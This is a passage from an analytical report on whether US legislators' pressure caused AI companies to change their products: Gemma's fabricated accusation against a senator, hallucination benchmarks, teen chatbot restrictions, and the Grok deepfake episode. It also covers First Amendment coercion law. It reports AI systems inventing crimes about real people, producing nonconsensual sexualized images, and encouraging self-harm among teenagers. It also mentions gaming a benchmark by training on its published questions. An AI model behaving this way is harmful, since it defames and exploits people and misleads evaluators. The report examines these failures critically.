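Google has used withdrawal differently in another case, to give engineers time for a repair. At the same hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked why Gemini, the company's main AI model for consumers, had once generated an image of a Black George Washington. Erickson answered that Google had taken the product down, assigned teams to fix the mistake, and kept it offline until it was satisfied with the result. Schmitt told Erickson that Google might have fixed the image of Washington but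 had not corrected the political slant behind the error.

Gemma returned to AI Studio after five months. Google released a new generation, Gemma 4, on April 2, 2026, and offered it there from the start, according to The Tech Outlook's *Google introduces Gemma 4 model* (2026). Google's only stated reason for removing the earlier model, which had accused Blackburn, was that non-developers were asking it factual questions, and they could do so just as easily with Gemma 4.

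### Could Google have prevented the answer?

Google replied to Blackburn in November, and she criticized the reply in a follow-up letter on November 19. By her account, Google argued that such errors are unavoidable in all large language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio had done enough to reduce the risk (Blackburn, 2025). She rejected both points and told the company to shut its AI models down "completely until you can control them." Her office published the letter two days later with a press release, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

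She was right about AI Studio. She wrote that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications, that Google could not control what they did with it, and that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. The 200 million figure is probably a count of downloads, which would include many repeats by the same developers and by automated systems, but even a small fraction of it would be too many copies to recall.

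The dispute over whether the errors were avoidable is harder to settle. Google's position is true in a narrow sense, because a model is trained on limited text, people will always ask about things that text doesn't cover, and no company has eliminated invented answers. But a model that lacks a fact can also respond "I don't know", and how often it does so depends heavily on what its training rewards.

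Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points and admitting ignorance earns zero, so the model does better by guessing. If the test also takes away a point for each wrong answer, the average result of guessing is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

Admitting ignorance still scores zero, so guessing now improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A company that trains its models to do well on the first kind of test will tend to get models that confidently make things up. The company chose that target, or at least accepted it, so the resulting errors don't come from the technology alone.

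Google's own later models support the view that such errors are not simply inherent. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* put the rate at 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, a reduction of nearly half.

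When someone entered the question about Blackburn into Gemini, it didn't invent an accusation, and she took this as proof that the harm was "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology." This was weak evidence, because Gemini could have passed that test for reasons that wouldn't protect a school principal in Ohio whom nobody has written about. It is a larger model and may know more about a well-known senator. If it searched the web before answering, it would have found nearly three weeks of news coverage explaining that the accusation was false. Google might also have added a filter for questions about Blackburn.

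The 88% rate further weakens her inference. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the day before the date on her letter, so her staff may have tested an earlier version. But if Google's newest and best model nearly always answered even when it lacked the information, one good answer about one senator was poor evidence that Google had solved the problem in Gemini and withheld the solution from Gemma.

Blackburn had a better argument. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google found that adding training examples that encourage hedging and refusals improved the model's factual accuracy scores without making it worse at anything else. Google describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new "thinking" mode, so it had probably learned this well before she wrote. This kind of training is also the safeguard best suited to an open-weight model, because developers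 who download Gemma may never receive a separate filter, but every copy retains the effects of post-training, and most developers have no reason to train them away.

Google could probably have reduced the number of accusations Gemma invented, but not eliminated them. Blackburn's demand that Google "control" the model doesn't distinguish between those outcomes. If "control" means that a model never invents an accusation, Google and its competitors would have to keep all their models offline indefinitely. If it means giving a good answer about Blackburn, Gemini already did, and Google could have brought Gemma's API up to that standard in an afternoon by blocking her name.

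### A narrow patch and a general repair

Blocking her name would have been a narrow patch, a change that removes only the output someone complained about. A general repair makes that kind of failure less common, whoever it affects. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the two can differ.

Suppose users ask a model whether each of 1,000 people has been accused of a serious crime. Fifty of them have an accusation on record, and the model reports all 50 correctly. The other 950 have none, but the model falsely reports one for 95 of them (10%). One of the 95 is a senator, who writes to the company that makes the model. The company can respond in three ways.

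| Response | False accusations | True accusations reported | Share of reported accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| Block the senator's name | 94 | 50 | 35% |
| Refuse the whole topic | 0 | 0 | None reported |
| Train the model to admit ignorance | 19 | 45 | 70% |

Blocking the name helps one person and leaves 94 others falsely accused. It may not help the senator much, since a user can misspell the name or ask about the senator's office instead. Refusing to discuss the topic protects everyone, but users lose all 50 true answers, including those about convictions that a voter or an employer might reasonably want to know about. Training the model to admit ignorance reduces how often it invents accusations from 10% to 2%, which leaves 19 false accusations, and also makes it too cautious about five of the real convictions.

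Whether training is better than refusal depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with an unanswered question. Refusal would prevent 19 more false accusations than training but lose 45 more true answers, so it is better if one false accusation does more harm than about 2.4 lost answers (45 divided by 19). That seems plausible for an invented rape allegation, since a user who gets no answer can look elsewhere, while the person accused may never find out what the model wrote. For less serious claims, such as whether somebody once missed a tax deadline, training is probably better. Both are general repairs, because they protect people who never complained.

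The table leaves out taking the model off a website because that reduces how many people ask but doesn't change any of these numbers. If half the questions had come through the website, users would get about half as many false accusations and about half as many true answers, unless they reached the model some other way. The rate would still be 10% for anyone still using the model.

Repeating the original question is a poor test of a repair. In the example, the model stops accusing the senator after any of the three responses, so the senator's staff would see the same improvement whether the company had protected one person or hundreds. To find out how many people the repair protects, a tester has to ask about people who never complained, preferably ones the company couldn't have guessed in advance. The test also has to include some people who really have been accused, because otherwise a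 model that refuses every question would get a perfect score.

As in the earlier dieting example, the company has little reason to make more than a narrow patch, especially once the legislator who could write another letter is satisfied. As far as its public statements show, Google didn't make even that, perhaps because nobody can patch millions of copies on other people's computers.

### How often current models guess

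No public benchmark seems to measure how often models invent crimes. The nearest substitute is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions about business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%, although only 20% of its responses were false. The rate measures how often a model answers falsely instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer, which was Gemma's situation when asked about Blackburn.

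| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 86% |

The first three were the lowest rates the firm had recorded. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% while accuracy rose slightly. OpenAI therefore reduced guessing without making the model less knowledgeable. In October, Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy, so small differences between the GPT-6 Astra figure and the others don't mean much.

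More accurate models don't necessarily guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 46. This implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 70% of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a better net score, 54, because it was much more likely to leave a question unanswered.

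Companies could in principle train a model on this test's published questions until it answers those well and others no better, just as a narrow patch fixes only the examples in a complaint. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, the average difference between the public and private scores was 0.2 points, so there is little sign of it so far. Legislators could use the same method to check whether a company has repaired a model, by testing it on a private list of names.

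The 86% in the last row is for the largest version of Gemma 4. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* gives its accuracy as 20%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer about 199 correctly and 685 incorrectly, and it would decline or only partly answer the remaining 116. A small model can't store as many facts as a large one, so low accuracy is expected. But the model could decline the questions it can't answer, and it usually gives incorrect answers instead. Google released it less than five months after telling Blackburn that these errors were unavoidable. By the following autumn, Google had another model that almost never made them.

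That comparison is slightly unfair to Google, since methods that work in a large model may not work in one that has to run on a laptop. The result also doesn't show whether Gemma 4 guesses more or less often than the version Blackburn complained about.

Google's published tests don't settle that either. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compares the new models with Gemma 3 in mathematics, coding, science, long documents, images and speech, but none of its tables measures how often a model invents facts or says that it doesn't know. It mentions better results on "factuality metrics" without giving the numbers. Its safety tests found large improvements over earlier versions in every category, but the categories (child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment) don't include false accusations against real people.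 The report treats false text mainly as misuse that a user might deliberately get the model to write, whereas Blackburn complained that Gemma had answered a simple question with a falsehood.

Google may have tested for this privately. Gemma's open weights, which made the model impossible to recall, also let outsiders run the test themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the old and new versions, ask both about the same thousand people and count the invented crimes. This would take perhaps a few days, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

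## Whether the pressure caused the change: teenagers' chatbots and Grok's images

Little besides Blackburn's letter could explain why Google took Gemma off AI Studio the night it did. Most cases have more possible causes. Between August and October 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI all restricted what their chatbots would do with teenagers, and in January 2026 Elon Musk's xAI restricted Grok's images of real people. Members of Congress had demanded action each time, but so had parents, journalists, attorneys general and foreign regulators, some of whom could sue or fine the companies, which no senator can do.

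Legislators caused a change if, without their pressure, the company would have left its product alone, acted later or done less. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, so any judgment about the cause always involves some guesswork. Five tests can improve the guess.

### Five tests

Timing is the easiest test of whether a letter caused a product change, but it is also the easiest to misuse. A company that changed its product before a letter was sent can't have been responding to it, unless someone had warned the company that the letter was coming. If the change came soon after the letter, the company may have been responding to it, or to the same newspaper article that prompted the senator to write.

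A match between the demand and the change is better evidence, provided the demand was distinctive. Blackburn's was, because she named the model that Google withdrew. But when a senator asks for something that many parents also want, the company may do it without being much influenced by the senator.

Earlier requests that failed are the closest thing to an experiment on whether pressure caused a change. If a company refuses a request one year and grants it two years later, the request can't have been enough on its own, and whatever was new the second time deserves much of the credit. Usually several things are new at once, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

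A company may also change its model because of lawsuits, regulators, press investigations or business partners. A legislator's claim to have caused the change is weakest when one of these other pressures began earlier, pushed for the same change and carried a legal penalty.

The company may also explain the change publicly, but its explanation is weak evidence. It may downplay a letter's influence to avoid encouraging more letters, or exaggerate it to win a senator's goodwill. Internal records of who approved the change and when would often settle the question, but outsiders rarely see them.

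### Meta in 2023 and 2025

On September 27, 2023, Senator Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and urged him to keep minors away from the company's new chatbots. Meta didn't, and in its reply that October, a vice president argued that the company had to "build models on data from teens, as well as adults." According to Markey (2025), Meta also ignored a question about whether it had studied the effects of chatbots on young people.

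On August 14, 2025, Horwitz (2025) revealed in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* that an internal Meta rulebook allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The 200-page rulebook forbade chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Its permitted examples included a chatbot telling an eight-year-old that the child's body was "a work of art."

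Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg the next day. As chairman of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime, he opened an investigation, told Meta to preserve its records and asked for every draft of the rulebook by September 19. On August 19, ten senators from both parties, led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, sent Meta eleven more questions. Later that month, according to their national association, NAAG, 44 state and territorial attorneys general urged the major AI companies to protect children from such conversations.

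Meta had already changed its written policy when Hawley wrote. Hawley (2025) complained that the company had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light." The American Bazaar traces Meta's first response to inquiries Reuters made earlier in August, before publishing the rulebook. A reporter's questions therefore very likely prompted the deletion, which senators could not have caused.

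The larger change came on Friday, August 29. According to Reuters (2025), Meta was training its systems to avoid flirtatious conversations with minors and discussions of suicide or self-harm, and was temporarily limiting teenagers' access to some AI characters. Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* adds disordered eating to the list of subjects and explains that the blocked characters were made by other users. Meta had moved from revising its policy text to changing post-training and limiting access, which affect what teenagers see.

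The timing suggests that the senators' letters may have influenced Meta, which acted two weeks after Hawley's and ten days after Schatz's. The content of the changes is weaker evidence. The ten senators asked for four commitments (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025): no romantic relationships between chatbots and children, clearer notices that the characters weren't human, no targeted advertising to users under 18, and more research on children's development. The changes reported on August 29 covered only the first, which practically everyone who had read the Reuters story also wanted by then.

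Another critic's complaints fit the announcement better. On August 28, Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates technology for families, published a risk assessment of Meta AI. It found that the chatbot readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. The next day Meta restricted conversations about all three subjects, although the scandal over the rulebook had mainly concerned romance. Meta could hardly have planned new training overnight, but it may have known about the findings earlier, since testers and reporters often contact a company before they publish. The senators had also raised part of this, asking in the Schatz letter how Meta referred children at risk of self-harm to mental health services.

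The comparison with 2023 suggests that letters alone did not change Meta's behavior. Markey had less power when Meta changed course than when it turned him down, because his party had lost its Senate majority. In 2025, unlike in 2023, Meta faced a leaked document, a subcommittee chairman's investigation and a threat from attorneys general who could sue. The leak probably mattered most, because it led to the investigation and the letters and would have embarrassed Meta even without them.

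Markey wrote again on September 8, 2025, repeating his request for an end to minors' access to the chatbots, which the August restrictions had not achieved. In January 2026, shortly before a child-safety trial in New Mexico, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. If Markey's letters contributed to the suspension, they took more than two years to do so, and the trial date explains much better why Meta acted in January.

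Meta did not credit the senators in its own account of the changes. A spokesperson blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes for the rulebook's contents, and the company described the new guardrails as "an extra precaution." Hawley had asked for documents showing who decided to revise the rulebook, when, and why, which would have been close to a direct test of whether the pressure caused the revision. If Meta handed them over, neither side seems to have published them.

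### OpenAI and the September hearing

On September 16, 2025, three parents testified before Hawley's subcommittee at the first major congressional hearing on the safety of chatbots. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after forming a relationship with a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. A mother testifying as Jane Doe described how her son had harmed himself after using the same app. Hawley had invited Zuckerberg and executives from other companies, but they declined, according to Lima-Strong, so no company witness was there to make a promise under questioning.

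OpenAI made its promises elsewhere on the same day. It planned to build software that would estimate whether a user was under 18, and to send younger users to a more restricted ChatGPT. It would train that version not to flirt and not to discuss suicide, even in fiction. OpenAI would also try to contact the parents of a teenager who seemed to be in danger, and would give parents controls over their children's accounts. These changes combined an age limit with post-training.

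Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening statement that the companies were doing "Nothing, not a thing" about the harm. This was unfair to OpenAI by the end of that day, but it means he wasn't claiming a success.

The hearing probably did affect when OpenAI spoke, since a company that expects two hours of televised criticism has a good reason to publish its plans that morning. But the plans themselves had an earlier and more expensive cause, the lawsuit that Raine and his wife had filed in August against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On September 2, two weeks before the hearing, OpenAI announced that parental controls would arrive within a month. On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and four other companies to answer questions about chatbots and children. The companies were legally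 required to answer these questions, unlike a senator's.

*Uncommon bonds* (Chalfant, 2025) linked the new features to the Raine lawsuit and suggested that companies were acting "in a possible bid to ward off federal regulation." Both can be true, but the lawsuit explains more of the detail in OpenAI's announcement, which directly addressed the suit's central claim that ChatGPT had coached a teenager toward suicide.

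The senators at the hearing seemed to agree that courts could put more pressure on the companies than Congress could. Hawley predicted that the companies would not change until they had to face a jury. Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and a former trial lawyer, said that giving victims a day in court "gets their attention in a hurry." Both were arguing for bills that would make such lawsuits easier, so they had a reason to play down a hearing's influence, but their argument fits the order of events.

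There is less evidence on whether the products got safer than on when the companies acted. Common Sense Media's August assessment tested Meta AI before Meta introduced its restrictions. In November 2025, the same group and researchers at Stanford published tests of four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they still missed signs of other conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis, particularly in long conversations. This is roughly what one would expect if companies fixed the problems described in the lawsuits and letters but not related ones. The tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the changes made for teenagers, because OpenAI and Meta were also updating their models for everyone.

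### Character.AI and the GUARD Act

Character.AI went furthest. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the app's main feature, by November 25. Until then, they could chat for at most two hours a day. They would keep other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The company would also introduce a system to estimate users' ages. These measures limited minors' access, while adults could keep using the same models as before.

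The previous day, Hawley had introduced a bill, the GUARD Act, that would require almost the same thing. It would bar minors from "AI companions," chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Typing in a date of birth would not count as proof of age. The original text, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would also have required every chatbot to disclose that it wasn't human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that. A company could be fined up to $100,000 per offense for recklessly offering a chatbot that was likely to draw minors into sexual conduct or that encouraged suicide.

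This is a closer match than Meta's or OpenAI's. Few of the other critics had asked specifically for a ban on companion chat for everyone under 18, though Common Sense Media had recommended that minors stay off such products. The one-day gap is weak evidence that the bill caused the ban, because a company can't design an age check and a replacement product overnight. Character.AI must have decided before Hawley introduced the bill, but it could have seen the bill coming. Hawley told Semafor in September, in the interview Chalfant reported, that barring chatbot companions for minors was achievable. He also demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap two days after the hearing, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The deadline was October 17, twelve days before the ban.

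Character.AI had also been in court for a year. Garcia and Doe had both sued it and Google, which licensed its technology, in the autumn of 2024. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the company added parental controls that December. Character.AI argued that Doe's son had accepted terms that capped its liability at $100. In Garcia's case it claimed First Amendment protection, which Garcia told the senators the court had so far rejected. More families sued in September 2025. A small company whose main product was at issue in several deaths had a strong reason to keep children away from it, whatever Congress did. In October, California also enacted a law requiring safeguards on companion chatbots.

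In its announcement, Character.AI cited news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents. It didn't name Hawley or his bill, and "regulators" describes the Federal Trade Commission better than a senator. But the company's ban went well beyond what California's law required, and the threat of a federal ban is one of the better explanations for why it stopped offering minors its main feature instead of adding another filter.

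Timing alone can't distinguish these explanations, because Congress was acting on chatbots so often. The 75 days from Hawley's letter on August 15 to the introduction of his bill on October 28 included six congressional actions described here: the letters of August 15, August 19 and September 8, the hearing, Hawley's document demands and the bill. Forty-five of those days were either the date of an action or within two weeks after one. A company that picked its announcement date at random from this period would therefore have had a 60% chance of appearing to respond to Congress within two weeks. Counting deadlines or letters to other companies would raise that chance.

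The Senate Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 11, 2026, after replacing its whole text. By then it had 19 cosponsors from both parties. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Hawley will have to reintroduce it.

Hawley's bill also competes with a narrower one from Ted Cruz and Schatz, which would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reported that OpenAI supported the narrower bill, while the Raines, Garcia and hundreds of others asked senators not to let weaker proposals displace Hawley's. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package with family accounts in August 2026, according to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google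 Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026). In June, the House had passed a different version, which several senators called "toothless," as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported.

OpenAI had been offering parents control over linked accounts for almost a year when the committee voted. Companies can evidently influence legislators too, by making a change under pressure and then supporting a law that requires little more. A voluntary change credited to Congress may therefore also have helped the company get a milder law.

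It will be harder to tell what caused changes made in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states acting where Congress had not. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August. Ambrose thinks many of them are misguided, but even a misguided bill can lead a company to act before the bill passes.

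### Grok and the letter to the app stores

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, and replies publicly when users mention it. In the last week of December 2025, users flooded X with requests for Grok to put women from uploaded photographs into bikinis, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026). Grok usually complied, and some of the images showed children. Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed 24 hours of the account's output and estimated that it was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

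On Friday, January 9, Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Markey published a letter about the images, asking Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk's company had dealt with the violations. The same day, users who asked Grok's public account to undress somebody began receiving a message that image editing was only for paying subscribers.

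X seems to have restricted Grok's image tools before the senators sent their letter. Figueiredo (2026), in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, reported the restriction at 09:58 GMT on Friday, just before 5 a.m. in Washington. Smalley, in *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*, dated the restriction to late Thursday and the letter to Friday. Wyden's statement accompanying the letter criticized the restriction, so he knew about it by then. X may have heard about the letter beforehand, since NBC News had the story first and its reporters might have asked for comment, but nothing public shows that they did so before X acted.

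The restriction also wasn't what the senators wanted. They had asked two other companies to withdraw the apps, and Wyden said X's change would only "make some of its users pay for the privilege of producing horrific images."

Foreign regulators had stronger claims to have prompted the paywall. Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It contacted X on Monday, January 5, and gave it until Friday, January 9, to explain how it was complying, according to National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*. X introduced the paywall as that deadline arrived. The European Commission had ordered X on Thursday to preserve its internal documents about Grok. India, Malaysia and France had opened inquiries, and Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had indicated he was open to banning X. X's answer to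 Ofcom might explain the decision, but Ofcom appears to have refused a freedom-of-information request for it, citing an absolute exemption.

The pressure continued after the paywall. By January 12, Malaysia had restricted access to Grok, according to a photograph caption in Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026), and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general opened another on January 14. At about the same time, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked its users worldwide from altering images to show "real people in revealing clothing" and blocked Grok from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" the next day but kept its investigation open. The country-by-country block suggests that X was responding to regulators, since their laws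 apply only in their own countries and the senators hadn't asked for such a block.

The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on January 26, too late to have caused any of these changes. On January 19, Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) still described government intervention in the United States as limited.

### Pressure through a distributor

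The senators may have had more influence through Apple. Legislators can press a distributor to act against the company that makes a product. Wholesalers enforced the Comics Code this way, and an app store can act faster than they could. Apple reviews each new version of an app, its contracts already forbid offensive sexual material, and it can remove an app without going to court.

Musk's company, then called xAI, had little to fear from three senators in the minority. Musk had reacted to some of the images with laughing emojis, and the company answered reporters with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies." Apple had more to lose, because it has long told courts and Congress that people are safer when they get apps from its store, and it uses that argument against bills that would force it to allow competing stores. MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*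 quotes the senators' warning that inaction would undermine this argument. In terms of the compliance inequality, the senators were pressing a company that had a large L and could impose most of C on someone else.

Apple said nothing publicly in January. Its answer to the senators, dated January 30, became public in April, when NBC News obtained a copy. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that both X and Grok violated its rules and asked for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected the first update because the "changes didn't go far enough." After reviewing another round of changes, Apple decided that X had mostly fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. It approved a later version after further discussions.

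Apple's letter to the senators is much better evidence than a spokesperson's statement, because it described specific decisions that they could check, and a false statement to Congress can be a crime. Apple had reason to make itself look diligent, since it had left both apps in its store throughout. But it had no obvious reason to invent a rejected update, and xAI could easily have contradicted it. Apple's threat very probably caused some of the later changes to the Grok app.

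MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) overstates Apple's role in calling it the instigator of the changes to Grok generally. The published accounts of the letter don't give dates for Apple's rejections, so nobody can tell whether they came before or after X's announcements. Ofcom was also demanding answers in the same weeks.

Whether the senators caused Apple to act is less certain. Apple wrote in its letter that it contacted both teams after receiving complaints, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Those complaints might have arrived before January 9, and advocacy groups were also demanding that Apple remove the apps. The senators had at least made it harder for Apple to do nothing, and they had asked for a written account by January 23. Without that request, the public might never have learned that Apple intervened. What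 Google did is also unclear, since its answer to the same letter doesn't seem to be public.

Pressure on app stores works for other causes too. The Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* contrasts the companies' inaction over Grok with how quickly they removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. People could use those apps lawfully, and the senators plainly disapproved of the removals, but they were asking Apple and Google to use the same power. In spring 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff's office sent Apple another letter about apps that create fake nudes, *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026).

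### What Grok would still do

Both restrictions left large gaps. After the January 9 paywall, people could still create sexualized images in the Grok tab on X and post them, and the separate Grok app still made them without a subscription, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off* (2026). Paying subscribers could create the images as before. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune that the paywall put no meaningful limits on the model itself. He also doubted that payment details would help identify offenders, because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods.

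The later block did more for the public feed. Reuters reporters tested what remained by submitting clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking Grok to put the subjects in sexualized or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries their results:

| Test dates | Requests | Sexualized images produced | Share |
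|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters told Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they said they would use the image to degrade the person. Grok's public account was no longer producing large numbers of such pictures, but the chatbot was still making them in private.

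The drop from 82% to 67% might reflect a real change, perhaps one that Apple required. With so few requests, though, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. The company didn't answer when Reuters asked what it had altered between the rounds. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sexual acts, so the figures don't show how Grok handled such requests.

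Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. A general fix for Grok was therefore possible with existing technology, at least against straightforward requests. People could sometimes get around other systems' safeguards deliberately, and Schiff's letter describes an online community that did so until its host removed it.

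Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank's mid-January analysis also found that an overwhelming majority of Grok's user-generated content still showed nudity or sexual activity. In April, NBC News found far fewer such images on X but could still get similar ones from Grok, and some users had simply reworded their requests. X listed prompt filters, monitoring and frequent model updates among its safeguards.

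The restrictions were tightest on Grok's public account, where every image embarrassed X and Ofcom had the clearest authority. In February, Ofcom (2026) acknowledged limits in how the Online Safety Act applied to AI chatbots. The senators and Apple were also concerned with the Grok app, so any improvement there is easier to attribute to them than the changes on X are.

### How strong each claim is

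In the table, "strong" means that the company probably wouldn't have made the change when it did without the pressure named. "Partial" means that the pressure probably affected the timing or extent of a change that had other important causes. "Weak" means that the company would probably have done much the same at about the same time anyway. These ratings are judgments, and new evidence, such as an internal email, could change any of them.

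| Change | Credited to | Evidence that decides it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google removes Gemma from AI Studio | Blackburn's letter | Google acted within hours, on the model she named, while an existing lawsuit had not moved it | Strong |
| Meta deletes romance with children from its rulebook | Senators' letters | Meta acted after questions from Reuters and before the first letter | Weak |
| Meta retrains its chatbots and limits characters for teenagers | Senators' letters and Hawley's investigation | The same request failed in 2023, but the leak and the attorneys general were also new in 2025 | Partial |
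| OpenAI announces protections for teenagers | The September hearing | The hearing probably set the date, but the Raine lawsuit and the first promises came earlier | Partial |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | The hearing and the expected GUARD Act | The ban closely matches the bill, but families had been suing for a year | Partial |
| X limits image editing to subscribers | The letter to Apple and Google | X apparently acted before the letter, on or just before Ofcom's deadline | Weak |
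| X blocks revealing edits of real people | The letter to Apple and Google | Foreign regulators had greater powers, and the country-by-country limits fit their demands | Weak |
| xAI makes further changes to the Grok app | Apple's threat of removal | Apple described the rejected updates in its letter to the senators | Strong |
| xAI makes further changes to the Grok app | The senators, acting through Apple | They gave Apple a reason to act, but it cited complaints and may have started before they wrote | Partial |

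## When persuasion becomes coercion in US law

Senator Blackburn's letter very probably caused Google to take Gemma off AI Studio, but that doesn't make the letter unlawful. The test in American law is whether an official threatened to use government power to suppress speech that the government couldn't ban. Legality doesn't depend on whether the company complies, so even a threat that the company ignores can be unlawful.

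### The rule

The rule comes from a dispute over paperbacks in Rhode Island, where the legislature created a commission in 1956 to "encourage morality in youth." The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, so it sent distributors notices listing books and magazines it considered objectionable for people under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, received at least 35. The commission told the firm that the police had the list too, and wrote in one notice that cooperation would make it unnecessary to recommend prosecution. Soon after a notice arrived, a police officer usually visited to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein collected unsold copies of the listed books, including the novel *Peyton Place*, and returned them to the publishers.

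In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court accepted that Silverstein could legally have ignored the commission's notices. It still ruled against the commission, because the notices, which the commission called advice, were "phrased virtually as orders" and the firm had complied to avoid prosecution. Rhode Island's attorney general admitted that several of the listed books weren't legally obscene. A judge would have refused to ban those books, but the commission didn't need a judge's approval to list them. The notices also kept the books from adults, although the commission claimed to be protecting children.

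In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a more powerful official. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The NRA alleged that in 2018 she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A plaintiff has to show conduct that a company could have "reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" aimed at punishing or suppressing speech, and an offer of leniency can meet that standard.

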